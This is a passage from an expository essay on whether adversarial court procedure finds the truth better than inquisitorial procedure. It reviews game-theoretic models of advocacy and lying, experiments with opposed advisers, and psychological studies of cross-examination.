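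The example fits Shin's explanation for the result, that improvements in a party's information bring increasing returns. Raising the defendant's chance of holding proof from 0.4 to 0.6 changes nothing, because the court already finds for a silent defendant, while raising the claimant's from 0.8 to 1 lifts accuracy from 90 to 100 per cent. A neutral investigator gains five percentage points of accuracy for every 0.1 increase in the chance of holding proof, whatever the starting point.

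But the example leaves out part of Shin's model. If both parties hold proof with probability 0.6, the two procedures tie at 80 per cent, whereas Shin reports that the adversarial procedure is strictly better. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe Shin's advocates as receiving two independent signals about the facts, while the investigator receives one, so a court that hears both advocates may have more information in total. In the example, only the party in the right can hold proof, so the whole advantage comes from interpreting silence. The example also omits suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and it treats the chances of holding proof as fixed, although they depend on how hard people look.

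### Paying people to search

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models the search for information. A decision-maker hires people to gather information that takes effort to find, cannot observe how hard they work, and can link their pay only to the final decision. In this model, two advocates with opposed interests produce either more information than one unbiased investigator or the same information for less money.

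Suppose that a search for evidence favouring the claimant costs £1,000 and succeeds half of the time, and so does a separate search for evidence favouring the defendant. The court finds for one side if evidence turns up for that side alone, and otherwise orders a compromise. It is hard to motivate a single investigator who reports everything to make both searches. If the bonus is for a compromise, the investigator can earn it without searching. If the bonus is for a clear win by either side, one search earns it half of the time. Making both searches also earns it half of the time, because a second discovery cancels the first as often as it makes up for a failure, so no bonus, however large, makes the second search worth its cost.

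Using two advocates avoids this problem. The claimant's lawyer is paid only if the claimant wins, and has no chance of winning without searching. If both lawyers search, that chance is one in four. A prize of £4,000 is then just enough to make searching worthwhile, because a one-in-four chance of winning it is worth £1,000 on average, which is what the search costs. The same holds for the defendant's lawyer, so the court gets both searches for an average of £2,000.

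When evidence is harder to find, the court can still use a bonus to get a single investigator to search for both kinds, but it overpays. If each search succeeds a quarter of the time, the bonus has to be £8,000, which pays the investigator £3,000 on average for £2,000 of work. The problem would be worse if the investigator could hide evidence, because one who found both kinds could suppress one and collect the bonus when the court should have reached a compromise.

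One reply is to pay investigators for what they find. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information supplied, and also concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. Another reply is that money is not the only reason people search. The neutral investigators in Lind, Thibaut and Walker's experiment had no stake in the verdict, yet only partisans with weak cases clearly searched more than they did. Professional pride may therefore provide some of the motivation that bonuses provide in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Their model best describes investigators who would shirk if they could. It also assumes that somebody can pay both advocates, whereas in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains model parties whose private wealth limits what they spend.

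### One-sided selections before a trusting jury

In many trials, each side holds dozens of pieces of evidence that are true but inconclusive, and shows the ones that help its case. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) presents an idealised model of a civil suit in which the litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and show a selection of it to a jury. The jury is biased beforehand and treats the selection as a fair sample. It still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, provided that both litigants choose to produce evidence.

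*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) shows how selective disclosures by opposed parties can cancel out and what can prevent this. For example, two research groups might each hold many studies of the same policy. A fifth of the studies estimate its effect at 9 and the rest at 4, so the true average is 5. One group wants the public to believe the effect is large and releases only its 9s. The other releases only its 4s. The public averages whatever it sees.

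The result depends on whether a group can fill the space left by a study it withholds. If it cannot, the first group fills a fifth of its space and the second fills four-fifths. One in five of the studies the public sees is then a 9, and the average is 5, which is correct. If each group can instead fill all of its space with favourable studies, the public sees equal numbers of 9s and 4s, and the average is 6.5. Rare evidence therefore misleads the public when one side can give it as much space as the other side gives to common evidence.

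A trial that gives each side equal time to fill with its best witnesses is closer to the arrangement that misleads. The error would shrink if jurors noticed how many witnesses each side could have called, but naive jurors don't. Even in the better arrangement, the average is reliable only when there are many studies, and it is less precise than full disclosure would be. In Kobayashi and Froeb's later model, unusual evidence can also mislead the court, and neither procedure is always better.

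### Lies that cost something

In the models discussed so far, nobody can distort evidence. In practice, a party can slant its account or hire a more obliging expert, and larger distortions usually cost more. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, model this by assuming that both parties know the true damages and that each can claim a different figure. The cost of a lie rises with the square of its size, so a lie twice as large costs four times as much.

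With their formula, and amounts in thousands of pounds, a lie of *d* costs *d*²/2. Suppose the court hears only the cyclist and takes £1,000 off whatever the cyclist claims. Each extra pound claimed still raises the award by a pound, so the cyclist exaggerates until the next pound of exaggeration would cost a pound, which happens at £1,000. The court's deduction cancels the exaggeration, and the award is accurate. The cyclist spends £500 on exaggerating, but would receive £1,000 too little by claiming the true amount.

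If the court hears both sides, it can average their claims. An extra pound claimed then moves the award by only 50 pence, so the cyclist overstates the loss by £500 and the driver understates it by £500. The errors cancel and the average is correct. Each lie costs £125, so the two together cost £250, half the cost of lying when the court hears only one party. The court must weigh this saving against the ordinary expense of hearing a second witness. Opposition here reduces the total spent on lying but does not make the court more accurate, because the court was already right every time when it heard one party.

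The court's accuracy depends on knowing how much lying costs each party. Suppose lying costs the cyclist half as much as the court believes. If the court heard only the cyclist, the cyclist would overstate by £2,000, the court would deduct £1,000, and the award would be £1,000 too high. If the court heard both parties, the cyclist would overstate by £1,000 and the driver would understate by £500, so the average would be £250 too high. Hearing both parties therefore partly protects the court against misjudging the costs, a benefit that disappears when the court knows them exactly.

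Emons and Fluet also describe an equilibrium in which the parties testify in turn and neither lies, because an exaggeration by the first would provoke one from the second. When Emons and Fluet later let the parties decide whether to testify, the comparison with inquisitorial procedure came out much the same as it had without lying. The exception is when lying costs a lot overall and testifying costs little. Inquisitorial procedure is then better in the 2011 model however much accuracy matters, because the arbiter can order both parties to appear, which reduces exaggeration.

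In these models, the court chooses a number, and small lies produce small changes in the award, but many verdicts are yes or no. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, studied yes-or-no decisions with two informed, opposed parties. Equilibria in which the court always learns the truth still exist, but Vaccari considers them implausible because they require the court to draw very different conclusions from almost identical reports, at exactly the points where this deters a lie. In the remaining equilibria, the parties sometimes lie and the court sometimes makes mistakes.

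To see why, suppose that a driver is liable if the car was going faster than 50 kilometres an hour. Winning is worth 9 units to either side, and misreporting the speed by *d* kilometres an hour subtracts *d*² units. When the parties disagree, the court believes whichever report is further from 50, which is how Vaccari's decider behaves when neither side has an advantage. If the true speed was 52 and the injured pedestrian reports it, the driver has to claim less than 48 to win. That lie would subtract more than 16 units, which exceeds the 9 gained by winning, so the driver tells the truth.

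If the true speed was 51, the driver can beat an honest opponent by claiming slightly less than 49, losing just over 4 units by lying. The pedestrian may therefore exaggerate in self-defence. But if the pedestrian always exaggerated enough to be safe, the driver would stop lying, and the exaggeration would be unnecessary. No fixed pair of reports is stable, so each side sometimes tells the truth and sometimes lies, unpredictably. When their reports conflict, the court knows only that the truth is probably between them.

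With these numbers, lying occurs only when the true speed was within 1.5 kilometres an hour of the limit. If the penalty for lying is a quarter as large, that range doubles. The model therefore predicts that opposed parties reliably reveal the truth in clear cases and that mistakes are concentrated in close ones. Oaths, perjury charges and damage to an expert's reputation narrow the range by increasing the penalty, and cross-examination may do the same. When the penalty rises steeply with the size of the lie, as it does here, Vaccari finds that liars are more likely to tell large lies than small ones.

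Vaccari uses the model to show that an inquisitorial procedure may be better when parties can distort evidence. Shin had found adversarial procedure clearly better, but suspected that its advantage might depend on evidence being verifiable. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that adversarial procedure is safer in a dispute about authenticated documents than in one about what somebody remembers.

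### When a second biased source helps

A court without a neutral investigator may have to choose between hearing one biased source and hearing two. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares these options, with news outlets as its main example. A second source with the opposite bias can expose the first source's distortions, but it can also add its own.

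How much an audience learns from one biased source depends largely on how sceptical the audience is. The source tells the truth when the facts clearly favour its side or clearly go against it. When the facts fall in a middle range between these extremes, it makes the same inflated report whatever they are, so the audience cannot tell a good case from a slightly bad one. A sufficiently sceptical audience demands a more extreme report before it is persuaded, which shrinks the middle range almost to nothing. Such an audience can learn more from one biased source than from two opposed ones.

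A comparison between one source and two could therefore favour either arrangement if it assumed a sceptical audience for one and a credulous audience for the other. Sanesi and Vaccari use the same rule in both arrangements for how audiences interpret unexpected reports, and find that a second source helps if lying is costly enough for that source. As that cost rises, the second source's own distortions shrink towards zero, but its presence still limits how much the first can distort. When the two sources have matching costs and biases, adding the second always helps the audience.

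This means that the penalties for misleading a court matter as much as the number of sides it hears. An opponent who faces little penalty for lying may introduce new errors as well as corrections. Sanesi and Vaccari add that better decisions can lower total welfare, because a distorted report sometimes leads to a decision that benefits the sources more than it harms the audience. That matters for media policy, but less for a court, which has no duty to maximise the litigants' satisfaction.

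### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is the extreme case, in which statements carry no penalty and nobody can check them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, states that every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the listener learns nothing. This is true of every equilibrium if the speaker and listener have exactly opposed interests, or if the speaker wants the same decision whatever the facts. A claimant who would always say "I deserve to win" conveys no information by saying it, and adding a defendant who would always say the reverse does not help.

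Even if one of two advisers is honest, a decider who doesn't know which one may do no better than chance. Suppose that the answer is A or B with equal probability and that both advisers know which. A friendly adviser wants the decider to be right, a hostile one wants the decider to be wrong, and the decider cannot tell them apart. Whatever the friendly adviser would say when the answer is A, the hostile one can say when it is B, and vice versa. The decider then hears the same two speeches in either case, with only the speakers exchanged. Since each speaker is equally likely to be the friendly one, the speeches contain no clue to the answer, and the decider is right half of the time.

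The friendly adviser cannot prove it is the friend by being more eloquent or more detailed, because the hostile one can copy any style. Some information about the advisers would help. A decider who is 70 per cent sure which one is the friend can follow that adviser and be right at least 70 per cent of the time. Evidence that only the friend could produce would show the decider whom to trust, but that would no longer be cheap talk.

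There is a known exception when the decider has to settle more than one quantity. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 2002 result by the economist Marco Battaglini showing that two advisers can then usually be led to reveal everything, even through cheap talk. The decider relies on each adviser only for the aspects on which that adviser has no reason to mislead. For this to work, the decider must know each adviser's bias, and the biases must not pull in exactly opposite directions. When two sides that each want to win argue over a verdict of liable or not liable, both have a reason to mislead on the only question being decided.

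Little of what happens in court is pure cheap talk, since witnesses risk punishment for lying and documents can be authenticated. Closing speeches come closest, because a lawyer who argues for the wrong conclusion in good faith is not punished. They can still be useful if jurors can check the argument against evidence they have already heard. Jurors who could not follow the reasoning would be like the decider with two indistinguishable advisers.

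## Experiments with opposed advisers and known answers

In theory, a person who cannot tell a friendly adviser from a hostile one learns nothing from either one's bare assertions. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) put 324 students in that position and gave them two-choice maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test, with a minute for each. Students earned 50 cents for each right answer, lost 50 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for a blank.

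One group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter picked two students before each problem, showed them the correct answer, and let each of them tell the rest whether it was (a) or (b). The friendly adviser gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who didn't. The hostile adviser's gains and losses were reversed. Listeners knew that one adviser was friendly and the other hostile, but not which was which. The advisers sat behind partitions and the experimenter passed on their statements, so listeners could not judge them by voice or manner.

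### Fines, checks and reasons

The researchers then added rules meant to resemble those of a court. In some conditions, an adviser who lied paid a fine of $15, $5 or $1. In others, the experimenter checked the statements, either always or at random half of the time, and silently replaced any false one with the truth. Some of these versions also fined advisers caught lying.

In the last set of conditions, the advisers argued. Each had up to three turns to give a reason or reply to the other's. They could choose from a menu of sound and unsound reasons or write their own. Listeners read the transcript before answering. In one version, each turn cost the adviser $1.

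The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. The middle column compares advisers with advisers who faced no added rules, and the right-hand column compares listeners with students who worked alone.

| Condition | Change in advisers' chance of telling the truth | Change in listeners' chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | (baseline) | +14 (not significant) |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 | +56 |
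| $5 fine for lying | +45 | +50 |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 |
| Every statement checked, no fine | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Half checked, no fine | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| Half checked, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Reasons, free | −11 (not significant) | +44 |
| Reasons, $1 a turn | −5 (not significant) | +43 |

Surprisingly, a $1 fine worked about as well as a $15 fine. With the usual eleven listeners, a hostile adviser could gain at most $11 by lying, by turning all of them from right to wrong. A $15 fine therefore made lying unprofitable, whereas an adviser could recover a $1 fine by misleading a single listener. Boudreau and McCubbins point out that a lie about an easy problem fools hardly anyone, so even a small fine can outweigh the gain. The students may also have taken the fine as a sign that lying was against the rules.

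The results were different when advisers gave reasons. The friendly adviser always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so they always contradicted each other. Listeners still did much better than students working alone and, on most measures, better than listeners who heard only the bare statements. The gain must have come from the arguments. This is compatible with the theory, which makes an exception for reasons that listeners can check themselves, as they often can in mathematics.

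### Whether competition deserves the credit

Boudreau and McCubbins's results only weakly support the claim in their abstract that competition "induces enough truth telling to allow jurors to improve their decisions", and in the body of the paper they say that competition by itself tends not to help. They ran four main regressions, two on listeners' earnings and two on accuracy. Competition alone had a significant effect in only one, and that effect disappeared once they separated out the cases in which both advisers had told the truth.

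The gain came from the cases in which both advisers told the truth. In those cases, listeners earned about 25 cents more per problem, and their chance of a right answer rose by 37 percentage points. Otherwise, they did not do reliably better than students working alone. Listeners seem to have assumed that two advisers who agreed must be right. This worked well because both advisers lied on only two occasions.

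But the advisers could agree on the truth only when the hostile one passed up a chance to mislead. Judging from the regression figures, this happened in somewhat more than a quarter of cases. A professional advocate would probably not pass up that chance, and the hostile advisers in the experiment stopped doing so when they had to give reasons. The study also cannot show that competition made anybody honest, because its control group had no advisers and so it did not measure how often a hostile adviser without a rival would have lied.

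Boudreau's doctoral dissertation, *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?* (2007), had already reported a similar result from sessions with 144 students. Those who heard two opposed advisers earned 19 cents a problem, while those who worked alone earned 13 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She concluded that competition does not help by itself.

The dissertation also contains the missing condition, a single hostile adviser, and opposition looks more useful when compared with it. A $15 fine on the lone adviser raised listeners' earnings from 13 cents to 39, but a $5 fine left them at 10 cents and a $1 fine raised them only to 17. With two advisers, the estimated gain from either of the smaller fines was 23 to 25 cents in the 2008 regressions. One explanation is that a lone liar can hope to fool everyone, whereas a liar with a truthful rival can expect only to cause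 confusion, which may not be worth a fine. The comparison is loose because the lone adviser kept the role from one problem to the next, while the paired advisers changed each time. Still, it suggests that an opponent can make a weak penalty more effective.

### Weaker listeners and harder problems

The average effects might come only from the listeners who least needed help, which would be a problem for juries. To check this, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) used the same experiments but divided the listeners by SAT maths score and the problems by difficulty, counting a problem as hard if fewer than half of the students working alone had solved it. The table shows statistical estimates of earnings per problem, in cents, which is why one figure exceeds the 50 cents that a student could actually earn.

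| Condition | Weaker listeners | Stronger listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Statements only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 fine | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $1 fine | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Half checked, no fine | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Reasons, free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Reasons, $1 a turn | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that both fines and reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger listeners. The figures support this for fines, which left a gap of 4 cents or less. Their conclusion about reasons rests on the gap no longer being statistically significant. The gap was still 7 cents when reasons were free, the same as among students working alone, and 11 cents when they were not. A larger experiment might well have found a real difference. With reasons, the weaker listeners did earn nearly three times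 what they earned alone, though some were weak only by comparison, having outscored 87 per cent of test-takers nationally.

On a hard problem, listeners who read an exchange of reasons earned 12 cents, and those who heard only bare statements earned 13. Argument therefore did better than bare statements only on easy problems. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons for hard problems were too difficult to follow, or that the advisers ended up accusing each other of lying.

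Fines raised earnings on hard problems a great deal but did not always bring them up to earnings on easy ones. A significant gap remained with the $15 fine but not with the $1 fine, even though the larger fine removes every financial reason to lie. The conditions used different sets of problems, and that or chance seems a more likely explanation than the fines themselves. Listeners did worst under random checking without a fine, losing an average of 9 cents per hard problem. They may have trusted statements that the experimenter had not checked.

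### One adviser against two

Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, asked what a second adviser adds to the first. In their experiment, 192 students at the University of Trento played 30 rounds in groups of three. A computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and one student, the decider, had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser gained 800 points whenever the guess was "positive", the other whenever it was "negative", and the decider knew each adviser's incentive. The advisers saw the number and could report a different one, but they lost about 8 points for every unit by which their report differed from it. In half of the groups only the first adviser reported, and in the other half both did.

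Deciders guessed correctly 72 per cent of the time with one biased adviser and 74 per cent with two, and the second adviser made no significant difference to their earnings. With two advisers, deciders were right 95 per cent of the time when the reports agreed, but only 49 per cent when they conflicted. These figures imply that the advisers agreed in a little over half of the rounds and left deciders guessing in the rest.

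Adding a second adviser also roughly doubled the total spent on distortion, from 86 points a round to about 182. In Emons and Fluet's model, by contrast, hearing both sides reduced the total spent on lying.

In theory, a decider with one adviser could have been right every time by believing only reports of 96 or more, because an adviser who saw a negative number would have had to spend more than the 800 points at stake to send such a report. Real deciders were far less strict, and guessed "positive" about 80 per cent of the time when the lone adviser reported a positive number. Albertazzi and colleagues calculate that deciders with two advisers would be right only 62 per cent of the time in one equilibrium with frequent lying. The students did better because the advisers lied less often than in that equilibrium.

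### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast arises because the American experiments compared two advisers with none, while the Italian one compared two with one. A Trento decider with no adviser would have been right half the time, so 74 per cent would have looked like a success for competition if the researchers had left out the single-adviser groups.

The penalty for lying also differed. A flat fine applies in full to even the smallest lie, whereas in Trento an adviser who saw −2 could report 3, lose about 42 points and perhaps win 800. Lies were most common when the number was close to zero, as in Vaccari's model of yes-or-no disputes. The American listeners could also work on the problem themselves and, in some conditions, use the advisers' reasons. The Trento deciders could learn about the number only from their advisers' reports, and the advisers could not argue. But the deciders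 knew which way each adviser was biased, which should have made their task easier.

Earlier results with two advisers are mixed. Albertazzi and colleagues cite two experiments from 2019 in which consulting an additional expert did not lead to better-informed decisions, and another in which two advisers conveyed more information than one adviser did when the question had several dimensions.

A second adviser did help in an experiment where nobody could falsify the evidence. In Wu and Ye's (2021) *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, an adviser chose the accuracy of a test of a hidden ball's colour. The decider saw the choice of test and its result, then guessed the colour. Adding a rival who wanted the opposite guess and could run a second test gave deciders more information and higher earnings. Most of the improvement came from the second test rather than from the first adviser choosing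 a better one. Deciders still learned less than the theory predicted, partly because rivals did not always use their own test to expose a vague one.

### What a maths problem leaves out of a trial

Boudreau and McCubbins chose maths problems because they have known answers. They accept that these problems do not look like the decisions jurors make, but argue that the underlying tasks are similar, since jurors also begin with some relevant knowledge, often have little at stake, and increasingly hear technical evidence.

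However, the success of reasons in these experiments is better evidence about disputes over calculation or logic than about disputes over what somebody saw. Everything needed to solve a maths problem is on the page, so a listener who follows a valid argument to the end knows that its conclusion is true. A juror can follow a prosecutor's reasoning and still convict an innocent person if it relies on a mistaken witness. The experimenter also gave the advisers the correct answer, whereas lawyers have to look for evidence and may never learn what happened.

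The penalties were unrealistic too. Every lie in the fine conditions led to a fine because the experimenter knew the answer, whereas a court can punish a false statement only if someone proves that it was false and that the speaker knew it. Checking was even less realistic, because the listeners received the truth in place of the lie. A cross-examiner can only cast doubt on testimony, including honest testimony.

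## Cross-examination as a test of testimony

In a common-law trial, each side may question the other side's witnesses after they testify. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a standard American treatise on evidence, called this cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Langbein, who would leave most of the questioning to the judge, dismissed the claim as an article of faith. Wigmore himself soon qualified it, as *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) points out. He added that a lawyer "may make the truth appear like falsehood", and he admitted that people seldom think about why the method should work.

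### Liars and honest mistakes

Suppose a bystander testifies that a driver was doing 90 kilometres an hour before a crash. The defence lawyer asks leading questions, which suggest their own answer and usually allow only a yes or a no, because an open question would let the bystander repeat the damaging account. "You told the police 70, didn't you?" brings out an earlier inconsistent statement. Other questions establish that it was getting dark, or that the bystander is a friend of the victim and so has a motive to blame the driver. Legal textbooks also advise lawyers to jump between topics so that the witness cannot see where the questions are going, according to the review *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012). Afterwards the prosecutor may re-examine the bystander, who might explain that 70 was the car's speed when it first came into view.

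These techniques work better against a liar than against an honest witness who is wrong. A liar has to keep an invented story consistent under questions that are hard to foresee, while a witness who has sincerely picked out the wrong man has nothing to hide and may never contradict themselves. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, note that Wigmore was thinking of liars. Cross-examining a mistaken witness can help only if it brings out what made the memory unreliable and the jury understands how much that matters.

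### How often witnesses change their answers

In 2003 Zajac and Hayne reported an experiment in which they took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child four yes-or-no questions about the visit. The researchers had misled the children about some details, so not every answer was right. Eight months later, in an interview modelled on real cross-examinations, the interviewer tried to talk each child out of all four answers, right or wrong, for example by saying that someone must have told the child to claim they had tried on handcuffs. Zajac and colleagues report that 85 per cent of the children changed at least one answer and 33 per cent changed all four. The children gave up right answers as readily as wrong ones, and their final accuracy was no better than chance, even among those who had first answered every question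 correctly.

Nine- and ten-year-olds changed fewer answers, and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. But they changed 43 per cent of their right answers, and their accuracy fell considerably.

Suppose children give 100 answers, 80 of them right, and then change 43 per cent of the right ones under cross-examination. They would lose about 34 right answers, so even if they corrected all 20 wrong ones, they would finish with only about 66 right. In general, if a share *a* of yes-or-no answers is right to begin with, cross-examination improves accuracy only when witnesses are more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 80 per cent initial accuracy, they must be more than four times as likely.

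Cross-examination is therefore most likely to help when the original testimony is poor. In an experiment by Crossman, Segovia and Miller, experienced trial lawyers questioned 12 young children after earlier interviewers had repeatedly made false suggestions to them. The lawyers worked without a script, and many of the children dropped their false beliefs. With so few children, though, the overall improvement could have been due to chance.

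The style of questioning causes most of the loss of accuracy. O'Neill and Zajac asked some children the original, simple questions a second time, and their accuracy fell too, but the fall was several times larger among children who were cross-examined. Righarts and colleagues found that delay did not explain the effect either, since children did as badly when cross-examined one to three days after the first interview as when cross-examined eight months after it. When they asked the simple questions again a week later, accuracy returned to its earlier level. The children had remembered the visit all along and had merely given in to the questioning. But the final interviewer had been on the visit with them, which may have made it easier to go back to the truth.

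Adults also change their answers under cross-examination. In Valentine and Maras's *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), 22 students watched a film of a staged theft, and some discussed it with a partner who had seen a slightly different version. Four weeks later, they were cross-examined by a trainee barrister who knew which four points would help an imaginary client. Sixteen of the 22 changed their answer on at least one point, and overall accuracy fell by 26 per cent. Zajac and colleagues count four studies of adults, three of which found a significant loss of accuracy.

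The results depend on the kind of question. Adults often have trouble with negatives, as in "Is it not true that the woman did not go into the house?", partly because they cannot tell whether yes or no is the right reply. Leading questions have had mixed effects. In two online experiments with a total of about 500 adults, written questions that suggested a wrong answer did not reduce accuracy. A barrister in the same room is harder to resist than text on a screen, so these results are compatible with Valentine and Maras's and suggest that social pressure partly explains the effect they found.

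### Questioning people who lie

Most of these witnesses were trying to tell the truth, but Fogliati and Bussey's *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* also covers children who were not. The researchers coached one group to accuse someone of a misdeed they had not seen, and another to deny a misdeed they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and received no coaching. Most of the coached children lied in the first interview. In the second, cross-examination led more of them to tell the truth than repeating the ordinary questions did, as Wigmore would have predicted. But it also led uncoached children to withdraw true accusations and made children less accurate about neutral events.

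When a child backs down, the court therefore has to ask how often truthful children do the same. If 80 per cent of lying children and 60 per cent of truthful ones backed down, a retraction would be only weak evidence of a lie. A court that had thought truth and lies equally likely should raise its estimate of the chance of a lie from 50 to 57 per cent (80 out of 140).

### What people learn by watching

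Juries might still benefit if they can judge how a witness reacts to pressure, but people are generally poor at this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from more than 24,000 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths.

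Two older experiments on eyewitnesses are more encouraging. Turtle and Wells found in 1988 that cross-examination helped mock jurors work out what had happened in a film more than direct questioning did, although witnesses answered less accurately under cross-examination. In 1979, Wells and colleagues compared a mild cross-examination that used open questions with an adversarial one that sought contradictions and sometimes assumed false facts. People who watched the adversarial version were better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

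Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested a harder case, in which praise had made mistaken witnesses more confident. They showed 128 students a film of a man switching bags at an airport. Each student then picked someone from a set of photographs, but half the students got a set that did not include the culprit. The experimenter told some students "Good job! You got the guy", whether or not they had, and told the others nothing. All the students then testified on video and answered a cross-examiner's questions about whether anyone had commented on their choice and whether this had affected them. Another 128 people watched the videos, half of them without the cross-examination. The table shows the percentage of witnesses they believed.

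| Witness | Direct testimony only | With cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no praise | 66 | 75 |
| Mistaken, no praise | 36 | 30 |
| Accurate, praised | 64 | 72 |
| Mistaken, praised | 53 | 61 |

The cross-examiner got the admissions a defence lawyer would want. Every praised witness admitted to having been praised, and 92 per cent eventually accepted that the praise might have influenced them. Yet the gap in observers' belief between accurate and mistaken praised witnesses was 11 percentage points with or without cross-examination. Observers who saw the cross-examination may not have realised how much a casual compliment can inflate a witness's confidence, although they heard the examiner tell praised witnesses that, according to research, people in their position tend to report more certainty, a better view and closer attention. Among witnesses who received no praise, the gap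 was 30 points without cross-examination and 45 with it, but this difference could be due to chance, and the cross-examiner had little to ask these witnesses.

A lawyer can also put an idea in jurors' minds just by asking about it. In *Dirty tricks of cross-examination* (1990), Kassin and colleagues gave mock jurors a rape trial transcript in which the cross-examiner's question implied, without evidence, something discreditable about a witness. The question made an expert witness less credible to jurors, even if the expert denied the suggestion or the judge upheld an objection. It did not significantly damage the alleged victim's credibility.

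Jurors make some allowance for unfair questions. In a 2012 experiment by Zajac and Hayne, a child withdrew an accusation of abuse during cross-examination. Mock jurors then convicted less often if the questions had suited the child's age, but not significantly less often if they hadn't. Evans, Lee and Lyon found something similar in the transcripts of 46 real trials, where complicated cross-examination of a child was associated with more guilty verdicts. Jurors may have sympathised with the child, or defence lawyers may have resorted to complicated questions when the prosecution's case was strong.

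### Why re-examination matters

Fluet and Lanzi modeled cross-examination mathematically, assuming that all evidence is verifiable, so a party can deceive the court only by withholding some of it. A claimant who shows the court a helpful document may be hiding a second one that would defeat the claim. The defendant's lawyer asks questions meant to suggest that the claimant is doing this. Some claimants who are hiding evidence fail the questioning, but so do some who have shown the court everything.

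Suppose 100 claimants each show a helpful document, and none of the defendants has anything to show in reply. Seventy claimants have disclosed everything and deserve to win, while the other 30 are each hiding a document that would defeat their claim. A court that can't tell them apart finds for all 100 and makes 30 mistakes.

Now suppose the defendants' lawyers may cross-examine. The harsher their questions, the more claimants fail, both honest ones and those hiding something. The lawyers want as many as possible to fail, but the court will rule against the claimants who fail only if at least half of them are hiding something. So the lawyers make their questions harsher until they reach that limit. If 27 of the 30 hiders fail, 27 honest claimants can fail with them. The court then finds for 3 hiders and against 27 honest claimants. That is still 30 mistakes, but 27 of them now hurt honest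 claimants instead of defendants.

Re-examination makes such harsh questioning backfire. With a further question, the claimants' own lawyers could separate the worst-looking of the 54 claimants who failed from the rest. Most of the rest would be honest, so the court would find for them. Opposing lawyers who expect this will use fairer questions from the start, which a claimant fails only when concealment is the more likely explanation. If 18 hiders and 5 honest claimants fail, the court wrongly finds for 12 hiders and against 5 honest claimants, making 17 mistakes. A neutral judge who could ask the same questions would get the same result, so in this model questioning by the court can replace re-examination.

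The example leaves out the search for evidence, which cross-examination discourages on both sides. A claimant gains less from finding a document if hostile questions may discredit it. A defendant who can rely on cross-examination has less need to look for documents, so the court can infer less from the defendant's silence. If a defendant has searched hard and found nothing to contradict the claimant, the claimant is probably not hiding anything, but silence from a defendant who barely looked is much weaker evidence of that.

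In one of Fluet and Lanzi's numerical examples, a court that saw all the evidence would be right 85 per cent of the time.

| Procedure | Claimant finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Honest claimants who fail | Hiders who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
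| Cross-examination and re-examination | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

Re-examination does not always restore the accuracy lost to cross-examination. In a second example, the available questions make it easier to cast suspicion on a claimant than to clear one. With cross-examination alone, the court is right 71.7 per cent of the time, about five percentage points less often than with no questioning. Adding re-examination raises the figure to 76.0 per cent, still slightly below the figure for no questioning. An earlier version of the work, Fluet and Lanzi's *Cross-Examination* (2021), gives a more extreme example involving medical negligence. Once cross-examination is allowed, the defendant stops looking for the patient's old records and relies on questions that 92 per cent of patients with nothing to hide would fail. The court's error rate rises from 21 to 33 per cent.

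In the model, the court knows how the lawyers behave and draws the right conclusion from every answer. Real jurors may do worse, as Kassin's experiment suggests. The model's witnesses also never invent anything, so it cannot show how well cross-examination exposes a fabricated story.

### The lies that cross-examination may prevent

Defenders of cross-examination can reply that the experiments miss its main benefit. The American judge Richard Posner argued that it is most valuable as a deterrent. Some people who would have lied decide not to testify, and others tell the truth because they expect hard questions. Experimenters who recruit witnesses and then cross-examine them cannot observe this effect, because the lies it prevents are never told. Even in Fogliati and Bussey's experiment, the children lied because an adult had asked them to, not because they faced prison or wanted revenge.

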